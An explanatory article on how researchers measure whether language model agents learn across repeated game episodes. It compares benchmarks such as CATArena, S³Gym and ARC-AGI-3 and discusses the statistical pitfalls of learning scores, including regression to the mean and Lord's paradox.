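# Measuring how well language model agents learn, as distinct from how well they perform

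## Learning, performance and the games used to tell them apart

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reads a situation, makes a move or calls a tool, and sees the result. Most benchmarks for these agents record one result per task, which measures performance, meaning how well an agent does the task when tested. Since 2025, a smaller group of studies has measured learning by letting agents attempt the same task, or a closely related one, several times with some record of earlier attempts, and measuring how much their results improve.

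An agent that improves with experience can still score lower than one that does not. Suppose one agent scores 70 out of 100 on each of six attempts at a game, while another scores 30, 40, 48, 55, 61 and 65. A benchmark that tests each agent once will rank the first higher, even if it uses the last attempt. The second agent's improvement is visible only when its attempts are compared. Even with all six scores, it is unclear whether the second agent would overtake the first on a seventh attempt or has stalled. The first agent may be unable to learn, or it may have known the game from the start and had little left to learn.

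Prior knowledge also makes rising scores harder to interpret. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn2Play Bench* that an agent which improves on a familiar task may have learned a rule by playing, or may only have recovered one that its training text already contained. Much of the design work in this field aims to distinguish these two cases.

### The parts of an agent and the units of a test

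Researchers call the language model inside an agent its backbone, and the software around it the harness. The harness includes the tools, the memory, and the rules for when the agent reads and writes that memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as the same pair but calls the software a "scaffold". A learning result applies to the pair, because the same backbone loses the improvement in a harness that deletes its notes after every game.

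An episode is one complete play of a game, from the start to the final score. A round is a longer unit: the agent revises a strategy or a program, and the experimenters then have it scored, usually in many matches against other agents. Between one episode or round and the next, something has to carry over, or there is nothing for the agent to learn with. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, write this down as an update rule. Let $\theta^{(e)}$ stand for everything the agent can change about itself before episode $e$, such as its prompt, its notes and its settings, and let $\tau^{(e)}$ be the transcript of that episode. Then

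$$\theta^{(e+1)} = U(\theta^{(e)}, \tau^{(e)}),$$

where $U$ is the agent's way of learning. The steady agent above might have a $U$ that changes nothing. It might also have one that rewrites pages of notes after every game without touching the habits that cost it points.

When $U$ takes in only the agent's own transcripts, any gain is self-improvement. When it also takes in the attempts, programs or results of other agents, the gain is peer learning. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure both in tournaments between agents. *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using the same total number of attempts for each, to find out what other agents' records add.

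### Where an agent keeps its experience

An agent's experience can be stored in three places, and *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares all three on the same games. The simplest is the raw history of earlier observations, moves and scores, which the harness pastes into the prompt for the backbone to read before it acts. Nothing is lost until the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In one of the set-ups that Li and colleagues tested, the harness then drops the oldest episodes first.

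A second option is for the model to write something shorter, such as rules that seem to hold, mistakes to avoid, a plan for the next attempt, and sometimes reusable code. In the method that He and colleagues propose, one model plays and another rewrites the player's prompt after each episode. The second model also logs the moves that came just before a rise in score in one table and the sequences that led nowhere in another. In Fu and colleagues' tournaments, the agent keeps the game-playing program itself and takes it up again in the following round. Notes like these are compact, but they are only as good as the judgement of the model that wrote them. If the model draws the wrong lesson from a lost game, it may follow that lesson for the rest of the series.

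The third place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Experimenters turn past play into training examples and train the model on them, after which the agent needs no notes. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower, more stable and harder to undo than changing the harness. Shi and colleagues warn that training can permanently build a misjudged experience into the model.

Most of the studies do not update the model's weights. Shi and colleagues do so only in a side experiment on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, because training introduces variables unrelated to how an agent uses its notes. A handful of episodes also gives a training algorithm very little data, especially in games that seldom award points. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed several methods through 50 episodes of text adventures, and the scores of GRPO, a method that retrains the weights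 on the rewards an agent earns, swung widely throughout. So when these studies report that an agent learned, they nearly always mean that the backbone model received better text as input, while the model itself stayed the same.

### What a test before release leaves out

That is enough to cause problems for ordinary safety testing. When a government's AI safety institute checks a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests a fixed object, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The result stands until the developer ships an update, when the institute tests again. But an agent that gathers experience changes between updates. If an institute had tested the climbing agent before release, it would have recorded a score of 30. Five attempts later, the same version scores 65.

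Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They write $z_{s,t}$ for a system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, which includes its past inputs and outputs, its memories and its weights. The system's answer to an input $x$ follows a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so the distribution depends only on the input and a measurement taken at release still holds a year later. When $z$ changes, the same question can get different answers in different weeks, and two copies of one product diverge because their users gave them different tasks.

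Their three-level classification of such systems differs slightly from the three places above because it is based on how long an adaptation lasts. Learning in context ends with the session, learning in an external store carries over to later sessions, and learning in the parameters changes the model itself. As a remedy, they propose running a system through many possible sequences of experience in a sandbox before release, then forecasting how each deployed copy will change.

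This position paper by academics has stronger evidence for some of its concerns than for others. For learning within a single session, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite observed failures, such as accuracy that falls in long conversations and safety training that weakens. For systems with external stores or changing weights, they call similar failures plausible, arguing from one-off retraining. Their logical point, that one measurement cannot describe a changing quantity, does not depend on such evidence.

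### Skill, and efficiency in acquiring it

The distinction between having a skill and being able to gain one is much older than language model agents. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contains its best-known statement in AI, and traces two rival definitions through the history of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, which leads to tests of skill. A later definition, which José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, leads to tests of learning because it concerns tasks that the machine has never seen and that nobody has prepared it for.

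Chollet uses chess to argue against testing skill alone. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general ability that could have learned other skills too. Good chess is therefore a fair sign of intelligence in people. The same inference fails for machines, because a programmer can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited practice games. The resulting program may be hopeless at everything else. Chollet concludes that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

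Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Measuring it requires accounting for the scope of the tasks, how much they differ from anything the system has handled before (the generalization difficulty), the knowledge the system starts with (its priors), and the amount of experience it then receives. If two systems reach the same skill over the same tasks, the one that had less prior knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. Chollet formalizes this definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

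A language model's priors are hard to measure. The backbone has read much of what people have written about chess, poker and adventure games, and nobody outside the company that trained it knows exactly what it read. Experimenters therefore can't subtract the priors, but they can choose tasks where the priors should be close to zero, which is why several of the groups discussed here invented their own games.

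Chollet grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is all one wants from the system. A company that needs an agent to process one kind of form has no reason to care how well it would process another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, warning that a benchmark based on his definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle if it uses only that class. The objection is reasonable, and it applies to any learning score based on a single family of games.

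The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds its benchmarks on this definition. The newest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), counts the actions an agent needs to solve an unknown game on first contact and compares that count with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency, which goes a little too far because only moves in the game count, so an agent may reason for hours over each one without lowering its score. The score also covers only learning within a single play, as the player works through levels that build on one another. It does not measure how much better the agent would do on a second play.

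### Why researchers use games

Despite Chollet's complaint about chess, research on learning returned to games because a learning curve needs many results per agent and a game produces each one automatically. Pan and colleagues use three tasks. One is open-ended machine learning research, where each attempt ends in a written paper and the score combines quality judgements on several stages of the work. The other two are games, scored by the final balance or the league table.

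Games also let experimenters hold everything constant except the agent. He et al. reset each text adventure to an identical starting state before every episode, and argue that any improvement must then come from the agent's own learning. The reset removes one source of noise, but the underlying language model is still random and can play the same opening differently on two occasions, so a single good late episode may still be luck. ARC-AGI-3's designers guarded against a different kind of luck by running random play for up to a million steps on each game, to make sure that it could not solve any level after the easy first one.

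Games also let a designer control the rules. The designer can change one rule of a known game, invent a new game, or keep the rules and change the characters, objects or layout. Li and colleagues do the last two. In one of their twenty games, the player is promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. An agent that relies on what its language model learned about offices in training will do badly until it starts using what happens in the game. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from episode to episode while the underlying rule stays the same, so memorising a winning list of moves doesn't help.

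### What decides how much a game can show

**Familiar or hidden rules.** The four games in Fu and colleagues' tournaments are Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em poker, chess and bridge. Each agent receives the game's full source code, so it doesn't have to discover the rules, only how to play well. The tournaments also include variants, such as chess with a shuffled back row and poker with some hand ranks swapped, to make memorised strategies less useful. Li and colleagues give the player a goal and a list of legal actions but hide the rest. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must also work out what counts as winning. It sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo and a click.

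It is hard to keep a game new to the models being tested. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. For ARC-AGI-3, it withholds most of the games. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 reserved for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 for a private competition. Outside researchers can work only with the public games, which are also the most likely to appear in the training data of later models. The Jericho collection of text adventures, which He and colleagues use, has the same weakness because its games have long been public. An agent gets no explanation of the puzzles, but Li and colleagues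 suspect that the models already know something about the games.

**Fixed or changing opponents.** In a single-player game, a higher score means that the agent played better, luck aside. Against rivals who also learn, the score depends on both the agent's improvement and theirs, so an agent can improve in every round and still fall in the rankings because the others improve faster. Rankings also don't show progress that all the agents share. In a league of five, the average rank is always three, however much the agents learn.

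An agent that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain 5 points at most, so a learning score will make it look like a worse learner than one that starts at 30. Fu and colleagues chose competitive games partly to avoid this problem. Each match still yields a score between 0 and 1, but high scores get harder to earn as the opponents improve, and there can always be a stronger opponent. Scores near the bottom of the scale cause the same trouble. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a comparison of people and agents, reports that some of its games were too hard for this kind of analysis. A game that is informative for one generation of models can be too hard for earlier ones and too easy for later ones. On Nullify, an arithmetic puzzle in *S³Gym*, models were tested with written summaries, and GPT-4o never scored above zero, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a perfect 1.0 at their best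 checkpoints.

**Frequent or rare scoring.** In Jericho games, many necessary actions earn no points, and one wrong move can make the game unwinnable without warning. He and colleagues describe an agent in the game *Detective* that keeps trying to walk west where there is no way through. Each attempt earns zero reward, but so do many sensible moves, so the agent can learn almost nothing from the reward alone. It could learn that the way is blocked by reading the game's text reply. Li and colleagues' games similarly give a written response to every action but only one score, at the end of the episode. Rare scoring also makes learning curves uneven. Shi and colleagues found that in their sparsely scored games, a single success could greatly raise an agent's best result while barely changing its average.

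**Playing the moves or writing a program that plays.** In most of these experiments, the backbone chooses every move. In Fu and colleagues' tournaments, it writes a program that plays the matches, and it doesn't intervene again until the round is over and it can read the logs. Programs take little compute to run, so each pairing can play many matches, which averages out chance. But improvement then also depends on programming skill, because an agent may see exactly why it lost and still write a faulty correction. Fu and colleagues also had models play the moves directly, as a check, and concluded that coding a strategy is a different ability from reasoning about a position.

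The games in the main studies sit very differently on these properties.

| Games | Rules | Opponents | Top of the scale | Scoring | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, Texas Hold'em, chess, bridge (Fu and colleagues) | Familiar, with source code supplied; variants change some rules | Other agents' programs, revised every round | Moves with the strength of the field | Match results and full logs after each round | Writes a program |
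| DrugWars, a trading game that starts in debt (Pan and colleagues) | Adapted from a well-known game | None | Net worth, with no stated limit | Final net worth | Plays the moves |
| Splendor, a board game about collecting gems and buying cards (Pan and colleagues) | Familiar | Other agents, which also learn | First place in the league | League rank after a series of matches | Plays the moves |
| Minesweeper, Nullify, "Chess" (Shi and colleagues) | Explained in the prompt; "Chess" is about predicting where pieces stand | None | Low for strong models in Nullify | Rare or all-or-nothing | Plays the moves |
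| Tetris, Snake, Plants-vs-Zombies, Trust Evolution (Shi and colleagues) | Explained in the prompt | Preset strategies in Trust Evolution; otherwise no rival players | Differs by game | Frequent | Plays the moves |
| Twenty new text games (Li and colleagues) | Hidden, some against common sense | No rival agents | Scores normalised for each game | Once per episode, with text after every action | Plays the moves |
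| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation) | Hidden, as is the goal | None | Set by first-time human players | By level, counting actions | Plays the moves |
| Jericho text adventures (He and colleagues) | Unexplained, but the games are public | None | Fixed maximum for each game | Rare | Plays the moves |

No row of the table combines hidden rules with rivals that learn. The evidence on learning from opponents comes from games that the backbone model's training text may well cover. If an agent improves after studying a record of a rival's Splendor play, the record might only have prompted it to use advice from that text. The rule variants in Fu and colleagues' tournaments partly address this problem, but the agent can still read the new rule in the source code.

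## How a learning score is computed, and how it can mislead

Repeated play produces a list of results for each agent, one per episode or round. To rank agents by how well they learn, the experimenter has to reduce each list to a single number, a learning score. Researchers haven't settled on a formula for this. Three of the groups introduced above have used seven between them, and one group changed its formula between two versions of the same paper. The same results can look like a steep decline under one formula and slight progress under another.

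### The formulas in use

When agents rewrite their game-playing programs every round, a program's result depends on the opponents it meets. Fu and colleagues therefore keep every program and score each one against all the others. The global score $G_i^n$ is the average result of agent $i$'s program from round $n$ against the programs of every agent in every round. Six agents over four rounds produce 24 programs, so each has 23 possible opponents. A later program scores higher than an earlier one only if it does better against this common pool.

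The first version of their paper, from October 2025, derives three learning scores from such results. The main one is the average gain over round 1:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\left(G_i^n - G_i^1\right).$$

It subtracts the first-round score from the score in each later round, then averages the differences over the $N-1$ later rounds.

The second score, counter-adaptation, measures how well an agent's revised program does against the programs its rivals entered in the previous round. Because the agent has just had a chance to study those programs, it can score well by writing a program designed to beat last round's winners, even if that program fails against whatever the winners write next.

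The third score, the self-improvement score, is based on matches between an agent's own programs from different rounds. It is the Pearson correlation between the round number and the results, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, however steep the line is. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent improved. If each of an agent's four programs beats all the earlier ones every time, their average results are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the correlation is 1. An agent whose programs improve only slightly, averaging 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, also has a correlation of 1.

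In the revision of February 2026, Fu and colleagues replaced the average gain with a slope. They fit a straight line to an agent's global scores by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, and report how much the line rises per round:

$$\text{slope}_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,G_i^n, \qquad w_n = \frac{n-\bar n}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}(m-\bar n)^2}.$$

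Here $\bar n$ is the average round number and $w_n$ is the weight of round $n$. Over four rounds, the weights are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Fu and colleagues made the change because an agent can write a broken program in any round. Subtracting the first score from the last uses only those two rounds, while the slope uses all of them.

Li and colleagues report a slope too, along with a learning gain that compares the end of the series with the beginning. For a game $g$ played for $T$ episodes, with $y_{g,t}$ the average score in episode $t$ over independent trials, the gain is

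$$\mathrm{LG}_g = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_{g,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_{g,t}\right), \qquad k=\min(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor).$$

In a game of five episodes, the gain is the average score of the last two episodes minus the average of the first two. In the harder games, which last ten episodes, it is the average of the last three minus the average of the first three. An agent that improves by one point per episode therefore has a gain of 3 in the shorter games and 7 in the longer ones, although its slope is 1 in both. Gain and slope can also rank agents differently. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5 has the larger gain (23.0 against 19.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash), but Gemini 3.5 Flash has the larger slope (5.37 against 5.22 points per episode).

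*S³Gym* separates practice from testing. The agent takes a test before any practice and another after every three practice episodes, up to thirty. Each of these eleven checkpoints consists of three test episodes. One learning score is the plain difference between a later checkpoint and the first. The other is the positive area above the starting score:

$$\mathrm{AUC}^{+} = \int_0^{30} \max\left(0,\; y(x)-y_0\right)dx.$$

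To compute a learning score, one plots the test scores against the number of practice episodes, joins the points with straight lines, and draws a horizontal line at the starting score $y_0$. The learning score is the area above this line and below the curve, so stretches where the curve falls below the line count as zero. The area is in the units of the game's own score, so *S³Gym* advises against comparing areas between games.

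### One series under every formula

The agent from the opening example, whose scores rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a learner on all these measures. An agent that starts well, collapses and recovers, with scores of 0.80, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80, counts as a learner on some of them but not others.

| Learning score | Steady climb | Collapse and recovery |
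|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the first result | +0.24 | −0.37 |
| Last result minus first | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Last results minus first results, averaged | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| Least-squares slope | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Pearson correlation with round number | +0.99 | +0.04 |
| Positive area above the starting score | 1.02 | 0 |

The table leaves out counter-adaptation because it depends on the results of particular pairings. The table's Pearson correlations are calculated directly from the series, without the matches between an agent's own programs.

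For the second agent, the average gain is −0.37 because the two bad rounds count fully against a high start. The slope is close to zero. The positive area is exactly zero because the agent never rises above 0.80, and it would also be zero if the agent had stayed at 0.20 to the end. Such a lasting drop occurred when *S³Gym* retrained the small model Qwen3-8B on its own play. The model's score on Plants-vs-Zombies fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there, so its positive area is zero, the same as if training had changed nothing.

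A published result changes sign in a similar way. In the first version of Fu and colleagues' paper, Claude 4 Sonnet playing Gomoku has a starting score of 0.88 and an average gain of −0.447, a severe decline. In the second version, the starting score is the same, but the learning score is a slope of +0.030, a mild improvement.

The change of formula alone could produce this reversal. For example, global scores of 0.85, 0.03, 0.33 and 0.85 would give exactly these two figures. But if both figures came from the same four rounds, Claude's second program must have scored about 0.82 less than its fourth, and so no more than 0.18, since the maximum score is 1. A smaller Gomoku comparison in the second version gives Claude's second program 0.951, up from 0.814 for its first. If that comparison used the program from the main run, the figures in the two versions come from different results in the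 later rounds.

The versions also differ on repetition. The first describes each tournament as repeated four times. In the second, the main results come from a single run because long runs are expensive, and only the first two rounds were run four times to check stability. Fu and colleagues conclude from this check that the agents' rankings are highly consistent, but the rankings on Gomoku are less so. Claude's rank there had a standard deviation of 1.58 in the first round and 1.48 in the second, and randomly ranking six agents four times would typically give about 1.5. With that much variation, another single run might give Claude a slope of the opposite sign.

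### A lucky start looks like poor learning

Suppose two agents each have an expected score of 0.50 at a game, and neither learns anything. One gets lucky in its first episode and scores 0.60, while the other gets unlucky and scores 0.40. Both score 0.50 afterwards. Their gains are −0.10 and +0.10, so the agent that started lower looks like the better learner.

In symbols, let an agent's first result be $x = s + e_1$, its real skill plus luck, and its later result $y = s + g + e_2$, where $g$ is what it really learned. The gain is then

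$$y - x = g + e_2 - e_1.$$

The luck in the first result, $e_1$, is added to the starting score and subtracted from the gain. If real skill, real learning and luck are all unrelated, the covariance between starting score and gain is $-\sigma_e^2$, the negative of the luck's variance. A study that plots gain against starting score will therefore tend to find that strong starters learn less, even when they don't.

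The size of the effect depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores between agents that reflects real differences between them. Suppose single results have a reliability of 0.8, which would be good for a game involving chance, and that no agent learns at all. The correlation between the starting score and the last-minus-first gain is then −0.32. For the average gain over four rounds it is worse, at −0.39, because averaging reduces the noise in the later rounds but not in the first. For the slope it is only slightly better, at −0.30.

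Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Lord (1962), in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, discussed it using people's weights. He recommended holding initial weight constant when looking for causes of weight gain, since otherwise one may find variables that are merely correlated with initial weight. Likewise, if agents with larger backbones tend to start with higher scores, an uncorrected gain score may make it look as if size hinders learning.

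### Little room at the top

The ceiling on scores limits the slopes of agents that start high, as well as their gains. If an agent's score never falls over four rounds, its steepest possible slope is 0.04 per round from a start of 0.90 and 0.32 from a start of 0.20. This creates another negative relation between starting score and learning score. Repeating the test doesn't remove it, because it isn't caused by chance.

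A lower score in the second of four rounds makes the fitted line steeper, because that round falls in the first half of the series. The agent that starts at 0.90 could raise its best possible slope from 0.04 to 0.13 by scoring zero in round 2 and then perfectly in rounds 3 and 4. Least squares does soften the effect of a single failure, as Fu and colleagues intended, but whether the failure raises or lowers the slope depends on when it comes.

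One correction is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible, so that a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as one half when the maximum score is 1. This allows fairer comparisons between agents in the middle of the scale. Near the top, it magnifies noise because the largest possible gain is small. If an agent starts at 0.95, a chance drop of 0.05 gives it a learning score of −1.

### Differences are less reliable than scores

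The objection with the longest history comes from psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, where researchers wanted to know which pupils had gained most between two tests. If both tests have the same spread of scores, the reliability of the difference is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1-r},$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of each test and $r$ the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to $(0.8-0.7)/(1-0.7) = 0.33$. Two good tests thus yield a poor measure of change, in which two thirds of the variation between pupils is noise. The reason is that subtraction cancels what the two scores share, mostly stable skill, while the luck in both remains.

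In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) examined earlier corrections to change scores and suggested improvements. They then reviewed why people wanted change scores, and recommended procedures that answer the research question or support the personnel decision without estimating any individual's change. For agents, this would often mean comparing final scores rather than gains between conditions, such as the same backbone with and without a memory.

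However, *Critique of Difference Scores*, a chapter of course notes, concludes from the algebra that differences may be an entirely appropriate measure when true gains vary a lot. If some pupils in the example had learned far more than others and changed the ranking, so that the correlation between the two tests was 0.2 instead of 0.7, the reliability of the difference would be 0.75. The reliability of a learning score therefore depends partly on how much the agents differ in learning, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out.

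Reliability also matters less when the question is whether agents learn at all. If every agent gained 0.10, the gains would be useless for ranking them, but the average gain would still be good evidence of learning. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, accept that a difference score can give a powerful test in a controlled experiment, but add that this requires the underlying measurement to be reliable.

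For a claim about one agent, the usual remedy is to put an interval around the estimated change. Maassen (2020) describes this method in *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change* and warns that the interval is sound only if the standard error is adequate. Suppose scores vary between agents with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.8. The 95 per cent interval around a single agent's gain then extends about 0.25 either side of the estimate, so an apparent improvement of 0.20 could be luck.

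A no-memory control measures this noise directly, because the harness wipes the agent's record between episodes and the agent can't learn from one to the next. Li and colleagues ran this control with three backbones, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 had a gain of +0.3 points, close to the expected zero, but Claude Opus 5 had −5.1, even though the figure draws on twenty games with three trials each. Four of the five memory methods they tried with Claude Opus 5 had gains between 9.4 and 12.3 points. All four are well above the control, so the agent probably did learn with each of them. But the four gains differ from one another by less than the control differs from zero, so their order is hard to trust.

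### How fluctuation adds to the positive area

Good and bad luck partly cancel in a slope or an average gain, but not in the positive area, where results above the starting score add to the total and results below it count as zero. For results of 0.50, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.20, the average gain is 0 and the slope is −0.06, but the positive area is 0.375.

The arithmetic puzzle Nullify in *S³Gym* shows this effect in real results. When the agents worked from their raw history, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 both had a positive area of 1.000, although GPT-4.1's average success rate over the eleven checkpoints was 0.030 and GPT-5.5's was 0.545. Each checkpoint had three test episodes, so GPT-4.1 succeeded in one episode out of 33. That success raised one checkpoint to 0.33, and the triangle it forms with its neighbours has an area of exactly 1. GPT-5.5 succeeded about 18 times, but its figures are consistent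 only with a start of two successes in three episodes, which left it little room to rise.

GPT-4o also averaged 0.030, but its area is only 0.500. Its one success must have come at the last checkpoint, where the curve ends, so only half the triangle is counted. If it had come at the first checkpoint, the area would have been zero, so the score here depends on when an agent was lucky.

An agent that cannot learn, and solves each Nullify puzzle with a probability of one half throughout, has an expected positive area of about 4.2 over eleven checkpoints. If it fails all three of its first puzzles, which happens one time in eight, its expected area is more than 14. Of the fourteen Nullify areas that *S³Gym* reports for its main models, only two exceed 4.2. GPT-5.5 has an area of 7.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash has 5.6, both working from written summaries. They solved 58 and 45 per cent of their test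 puzzles, so the agent that cannot learn is a fair comparison, and luck alone could account for either area. With three pass-or-fail episodes per checkpoint, the measure can't tell persistent improvement from isolated peaks, which is what *S³Gym* presents it as doing.

### Lord's paradox

If luck in the starting score distorts gains, one possible correction is to compare only agents that started at the same level. Statisticians do this with analysis of covariance, which adjusts later results for earlier ones. However, the adjustment can create a difference between groups whose gains do not differ.

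Lord (1967) set out the problem in *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*. *Lord's Paradox*, from the same course notes, gives his example, in which a university weighs its students in September and again in June to study how its dining-hall food affects men and women. Some students gain weight and others lose it, but the distribution of weights within each sex stays the same. One statistician finds that the average gain is zero for both sexes, and so sees no difference between them. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September, and finds that the men weigh more in June, on average.

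Both calculations are correct. If a man and a woman weigh the same, he is probably light for a man and she is probably heavy for a woman, and each tends to drift back towards the average of their own group. The same can happen with agents. Suppose no agent learns, and agents average 0.70 with harness A and 0.50 with harness B. If the correlation between first and later results within each group is 0.5, agents that start at 0.60 will later average 0.65 with A and 0.55 with B. The adjusted comparison then gives harness A a learning advantage of 0.10, even though no agent learned.

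According to Shiffrin's *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated by Lord's Paradox*, Lord meant his example as a warning that adjusting without good reason is absurd, but the word "paradox" misled readers into thinking that the adjusted answer might be valid. Lord published a clarification in 1969, and the argument has continued since. The paradox also has practical consequences outside psychology. *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences* (Wainer and Brown, 2007) illustrates it with medical school admission and licensing data.

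Experimenters studying agents can often avoid the dispute because, unlike Lord's university, they can create the groups themselves. If they run the same backbone many times, keeping its memory in half the runs and wiping it in the other half, the two groups have the same expected starting score, so raw gains and adjusted results agree on average. The paradox returns when a study compares different backbones, because nobody can assign a model its starting skill at random.

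### Repeated runs, longer series and joint models

Repeating the whole experiment reduces the effect of luck on every term. In the earlier example, where single results had a reliability of 0.8 and gains only 0.33, averaging four independent runs raises the reliability of the gains to 0.67 and halves the interval around each agent's gain. The repeats have to cover the agent's learning as well as the matches. Fu and colleagues replay the same programs against one another many times, which shows precisely how good those programs are but not whether the agent would write equally good ones if it started again.

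With several runs, an experimenter can also take the starting score from one set of runs and the gain from another. The luck in the two numbers is then independent, so it no longer creates a false negative correlation between them. The gains are still noisy, but the noise no longer biases them in one direction.

Adding rounds helps some formulas more than others. Kissane, in *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change*, answers Cronbach and Furby's pessimism by proposing to study change as a rate. If each result is equally noisy, a rate estimated as a slope is about four times as precise with ten rounds as with four. Its false correlation with the starting score also shrinks, from −0.30 to −0.22. But the false correlation for the average gain grows, from −0.39 to −0.42, because the average of the later rounds becomes more precise while the single starting score stays as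 noisy as before.

Longer series pose a different problem, because agents rarely improve along a straight line. Fu and colleagues extended two of their tasks to seven rounds and found most of the improvement in the early ones, so they used four rounds in the main experiments. An agent that scores 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80 has a slope of 0.21. If it then scores 0.80 for three more rounds, the slope drops to 0.09, although its score has not fallen. Slopes from series of different lengths are therefore comparable only if learning is still under way at the end of both.

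The most thorough answer is to estimate starting skill and growth together, in a single model of all the agents' results:

$$y_{i,t} = a_i + b_i t + e_{i,t}.$$

Each agent $i$ has its own starting level $a_i$ and growth rate $b_i$, and $e_{i,t}$ is its luck in attempt $t$. The model fits the lines for all agents together and estimates how much $a$ and $b$ vary across agents, how strongly they correlate, and how large the luck is. Because luck has its own term, the estimated correlation is between real starting levels and real growth rates. The model also pulls an extreme estimate towards the group average when there is little evidence for it, so one lucky series distorts the ranking less.

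Such a model can account for ceilings if the experimenter first converts success rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.68. The model still can't estimate learning for agents that start at a perfect score, because their results contain no information about what they could have learned. It also needs many agents to estimate a correlation between starting level and growth, but a tournament between six backbones supplies only six pairs of values.

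## Tournaments in which agents rewrite their game programs

Fu and colleagues' CATArena tournament measures how well agents learn while their rivals are also learning. Over four rounds, each agent writes and improves a program that plays for it.

### From source code to a second attempt

In round 1, the agent gets the game's source code, a developer guide and a simple sample player. It must build a player that is as strategic and competitive as possible. The player must run as a small web service, to which the game server sends a request whenever it is the player's turn to move. The agent may test the player in practice games but must not change the game's code.

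In Gomoku, chess and bridge, every program then plays every other. A chess pairing lasts 16 games, with the colours swapped after each. Bridge matches come in pairs that use the same cards with the seats exchanged, so that neither side benefits from better cards. A program has ten seconds for each move. Texas Hold'em can't work in pairs, so the programs play at larger tables, with three seconds for each move.

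Before round 2, each agent receives the rankings, the logs of every move, and the source code of every program in the tournament. Fu and colleagues warn the agents that the logs are very large and tell them to learn from the code. Each agent then revises or replaces its program, and the cycle repeats until every agent has written four programs.

### Why every version plays every other

Results within a round hide any progress that all the agents share, so Fu and colleagues hold one more tournament after the last round, with all 24 programs in it. The results fill a square matrix with a row and a column for every program, in which the entry

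$$W_{i,j}^{n,m} \in [0,1]$$

is the average result of agent $i$'s program from round $n$ against agent $j$'s program from round $m$. The average of a row is that program's global score.

This matrix shows shared progress. If every program beats those from earlier rounds and draws with those from its own round, a first-round program draws with five of its 23 opponents and loses to the other 18, for a global score of 0.11. Programs from rounds 2, 3 and 4 score 0.37, 0.63 and 0.89.

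The matrix also shows when improvements work only against the previous round's rivals. In the first version of the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's revised Gomoku programs scored 0.35 points higher against those rivals than the programs they replaced did, but its later programs averaged 0.07 points lower than its first against the whole pool.

A global score depends on which programs entered. No outside opponent fixes the scale, so a score of 0.6 among these programs could be 0.3 among better ones. The scale also differs by game. In the final tournament, Hold'em programs play at tables of twelve and are scored by the share of tables they win, which averages one in twelve. A gain of 0.10, modest in chess, is therefore very large in Hold'em.

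### Who learned, and at what

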